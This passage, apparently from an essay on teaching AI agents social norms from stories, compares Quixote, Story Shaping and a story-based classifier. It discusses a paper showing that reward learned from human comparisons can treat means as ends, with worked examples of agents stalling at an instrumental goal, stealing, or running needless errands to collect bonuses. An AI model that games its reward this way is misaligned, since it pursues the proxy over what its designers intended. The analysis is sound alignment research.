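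In a pharmacy, the ban on theft would be one of the rules, and the agent could learn manners from stories. Someone would have to separate the rules from the manners by hand, because how often an event occurs in stories doesn't show whether skipping it is rude or criminal.

### Means mistaken for ends

An event can recur in stories because people value it or because it leads to something they value. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) examines the same ambiguity in rewards learned from human choices. In its opening example, Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. In the second case, a helpful assistant would look for healthier ice cream, but one that assumed she liked vegetables would cook more of them.

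It might seem harmless to reward the means as well, since this should lead the agent to do the task as a person would. Marklund and colleagues show that it can be disastrous, using an environment with three states:

- a common state, with reward 0
- an instrumental goal, with reward −1
- a terminal goal, with a large reward M

The agent can move or stay. From the common state, a move reaches the instrumental goal with a small probability ε. From the instrumental goal, a move always reaches the terminal goal, and the agent then returns to the common state. A policy's score is its average reward per step.

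Now suppose the reward function wrongly assigns M/20 to the instrumental goal and is otherwise correct. With M = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, numbers chosen here for illustration, a full cycle takes 102 steps on average:

| Policy | True average reward | Average under the mistaken reward |
|---|---|---|
| keep moving | 9.79 | 10.29 |
| stay at the instrumental goal | −1 | 50 |

The agent stays at the instrumental goal forever and earns −1 per step, the worst possible average. The mistaken reward for that goal is only a twentieth of the reward for the final goal, but the agent can collect it on every step.

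Their first theorem covers rewards that mix the true reward r with the value V, which measures how much reward a state leads to later. Apart from scale and an added constant, such a reward has the form

(1 − β)r + βV

where β is the degree of confusion. However small β is, as long as it stays above some fixed positive level, the optimal policy under the mixed reward earns −1 per step once M is large enough and ε small enough.

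Reward learning can produce this confusion from ordinary human judgments. In a common method, people compare short clips of behavior, and a program finds rewards that explain their choices. People may judge a clip partly by what they expect to happen next, but the program treats their choices as judgments of the clip alone. Marklund and colleagues prove that in that case, with single-step comparisons and unlimited data, the program learns V plus a constant. With longer clips, it learns a mixture of reward and value.

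They suggest that this explains why an agent in an earlier experiment with *Montezuma's Revenge* climbed to the top rung of a ladder on the way to a key and stayed there. But their theorem about severe failure applies only to the three-state example, and they leave a more general one to future work.

V would do no harm as a potential function, since staying at the instrumental goal would then earn no bonus.

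Quixote's trajectory tree prevents the endless stay, because the agent can complete each event only once. But the bonus still rewards actions that are only means as if they were ends. Withdrawing money is useful only because it lets the robot pay, whereas paying is arguably part of the norm, since the customer owes the pharmacist the money. In Pharmacy World, withdrawing money probably brings a larger bonus than buying either drug, because presumably all the stories include the withdrawal, while some include buying the strong drug and others the weak one.

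One way to expose the confusion is to suppose that the toy robot already has the cash it would go to the bank for. It can then skip the bank and buy the medicine in 8 steps. If it does, it misses the first story event and so earns no bonus for the later ones.

| Route | Intended objective | Bonus of 5 per event | Bonus of 15 for paying only |
|---|---|---|---|
| steal | −16 | 14 | 14 |
| buy with the cash in its pocket | 12 | 12 | 27 |
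| go to the bank, then buy | 8 | 23 | 23 |

When every event earns a bonus, the robot goes to the bank for money it doesn't need, and buying the medicine directly is worth less than stealing it. Giving the whole bonus for paying makes the robot buy the medicine directly, as intended.

Paying may not be the underlying value either. If insurance covers the medicine, a customer can honestly leave without paying, but a robot with a bonus for paying would still have a reason to pay. Perhaps the norm is that people take only what the pharmacist has agreed to give them, and paying is the usual way to get that agreement. The stories would look much the same whether the norm was to pay or to get the pharmacist's agreement.

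### Whose stories, and which conduct

Riedl's main argument for using stories is that software is good at finding what recurs. In Science Friday's *How Do You Teach a Robot Right From Wrong?*, Riedl says that what a program encounters "over and over and over again" tends to be what a culture cherishes, and that antiheroes are a small minority. Riedl therefore opposes selecting the stories, telling Science Friday that this could unintentionally reinforce some behavior and telling Vice that a curator claims to know "better than all of society what is right".

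In Science Friday's *Storytelling Teaches Robots Right and Wrong* (2016), Riedl points out that people tend to describe what should happen, even when they write very simple stories. Someone who sometimes jumps queues will probably still write that John stood in line. A collection of stories can therefore describe better behavior than its writers show in life, which is an advantage over learning from records of people's movements, as Wu and Lin do.

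But how often an event occurs in a collection of stories depends on the topic. Crowd workers had John rob a bank because they had been asked for a bank robbery, so we can't infer from the frequency of guns in their stories that they value guns. A larger library might not correct for this, since murder is common in published fiction even though most readers disapprove of it. Riedl's argument also concerns the stories of a whole culture, while Quixote's experiments used a hand-written graph and sixty stories on one assigned topic. At the National Academies workshop, Riedl described such curated collections as useful for learning conventions but a bottleneck.

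A more basic objection is that what people commonly do may not be right. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) cites research showing that most people cheat a little. Trainers can remove the bad examples, but the machine's norms then rest on the trainers' principles rather than on what people do. Riedl opposes such curation, which avoids relying on the trainers' principles but leaves the machine to learn common behavior even when it is wrong.

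*Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), which describes Delphi, a system based on people's existing moral beliefs, notes that smoking indoors was once normal in much of the world. It adds that people are more likely to think others should avoid something if they believe most people do avoid it. People's ideas of what should happen therefore depend partly on what is common, which weakens the defense that stories describe what should happen.

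*The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that more data would not settle the matter. A choice can express a moral commitment, a whim, conformity or a misunderstanding, and observing more choices does not show what people ought to do. *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* (2018) concludes that imitation is less promising than methods anchored in ethical concepts, including hybrids that also use imitation.

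These objections show that stories cannot justify a norm on their own, but stories can still be evidence of local conventions. A designer who believes that a robot on errands should follow those conventions, unless there is a good reason not to, can learn much from stories. The designer's premise is more modest than the one *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* rejects, that machines ought to reflect observed human values in general. It also fits Georgia Tech's statement, in which Riedl describes Quixote as best for robots with a limited purpose and as a "primitive first step" toward moral reasoning.

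Somebody still has to choose the storytellers. When Science Friday's host, Ira Flatow, suggested that Riedl was putting personal values into the robot, Riedl answered that the values would be those of "whomever we choose to tell the stories". The bioethicist Jonathan Moreno told Vice that the choice of stories is "a political question" and that filtering is unavoidable. Using every available story doesn't remove the choice, because it favors whoever wrote and published the most. Riedl told the workshop that different cultures will need different agents, which leaves open who decides which stories each one learns from.

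Even a well-chosen collection of stories may not contain the reason for a norm. Arnold and Scheutz, in *Understanding the spirit of a norm*, argue that data alone is not enough to learn that reason and that agents also need common-sense inference. For instance, a customer who lets a sick child go first changes the order of the queue without defeating its purpose. A robot that has learned only the usual sequence cannot tell this from pushing in.

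The test for intended change needs a norm from some source other than the bonus. Stories can provide a first draft of that norm, but people then have to check it in situations the stories leave out, such as a long queue, cash already in hand or medicine that insurance has paid for. They should compare complete trips instead of single events, because a finished errand has no future reward for them to anticipate, which removes the ambiguity that Marklund and colleagues describe. If two groups of judges disagree about the trips, the same policy can pass the test for one group and fail it for the other.

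### The four systems compared

The table applies these distinctions to the four systems. The last column is based on the designers' stated aims where they gave any. *Learning Norms from Stories* introduced the classifier.

| System | Baseline | Form of the bonus | Did the optimal policy change? | Was the change wanted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quixote in Pharmacy World | −1 per step until home with medicine; no agent was trained on this | up to 10 for each next story event, which the agent keeps | almost certainly, from stealing to buying | yes for buying; doubtful for the reward for a failed examination |
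| Quixote in Robbery World | a reward for any ending, or for John leaving with the money; agents were trained on both | up to 2 for each next story event, which the agent keeps | yes, from a quick arrest or a quiet theft to a staged robbery | yes with hand-chosen matches and at a threshold of 0.7; partly at 0.8, without the police; no at 0.6, where John keeps showing the gun |
| Story Shaping | the game score | a fixed amount for each fact shared with the story, which the agent keeps | by the undiscounted score, it only narrowed a tie; with γ = 0.9, longer routes replaced shorter ones | yes for breakfast before work; doubtful for remedies that had failed in the story; for the thief and the thug, only as acting |
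| *Goofus and Gallant* classifier | the task reward | multiplies the task reward by a verdict, or re-ranks the actions | multiplication can change it; re-ranking does not, but the agent stops following it | yes for the peaceful superhero and the helpful clerk; no where the classifier marks down walking south |
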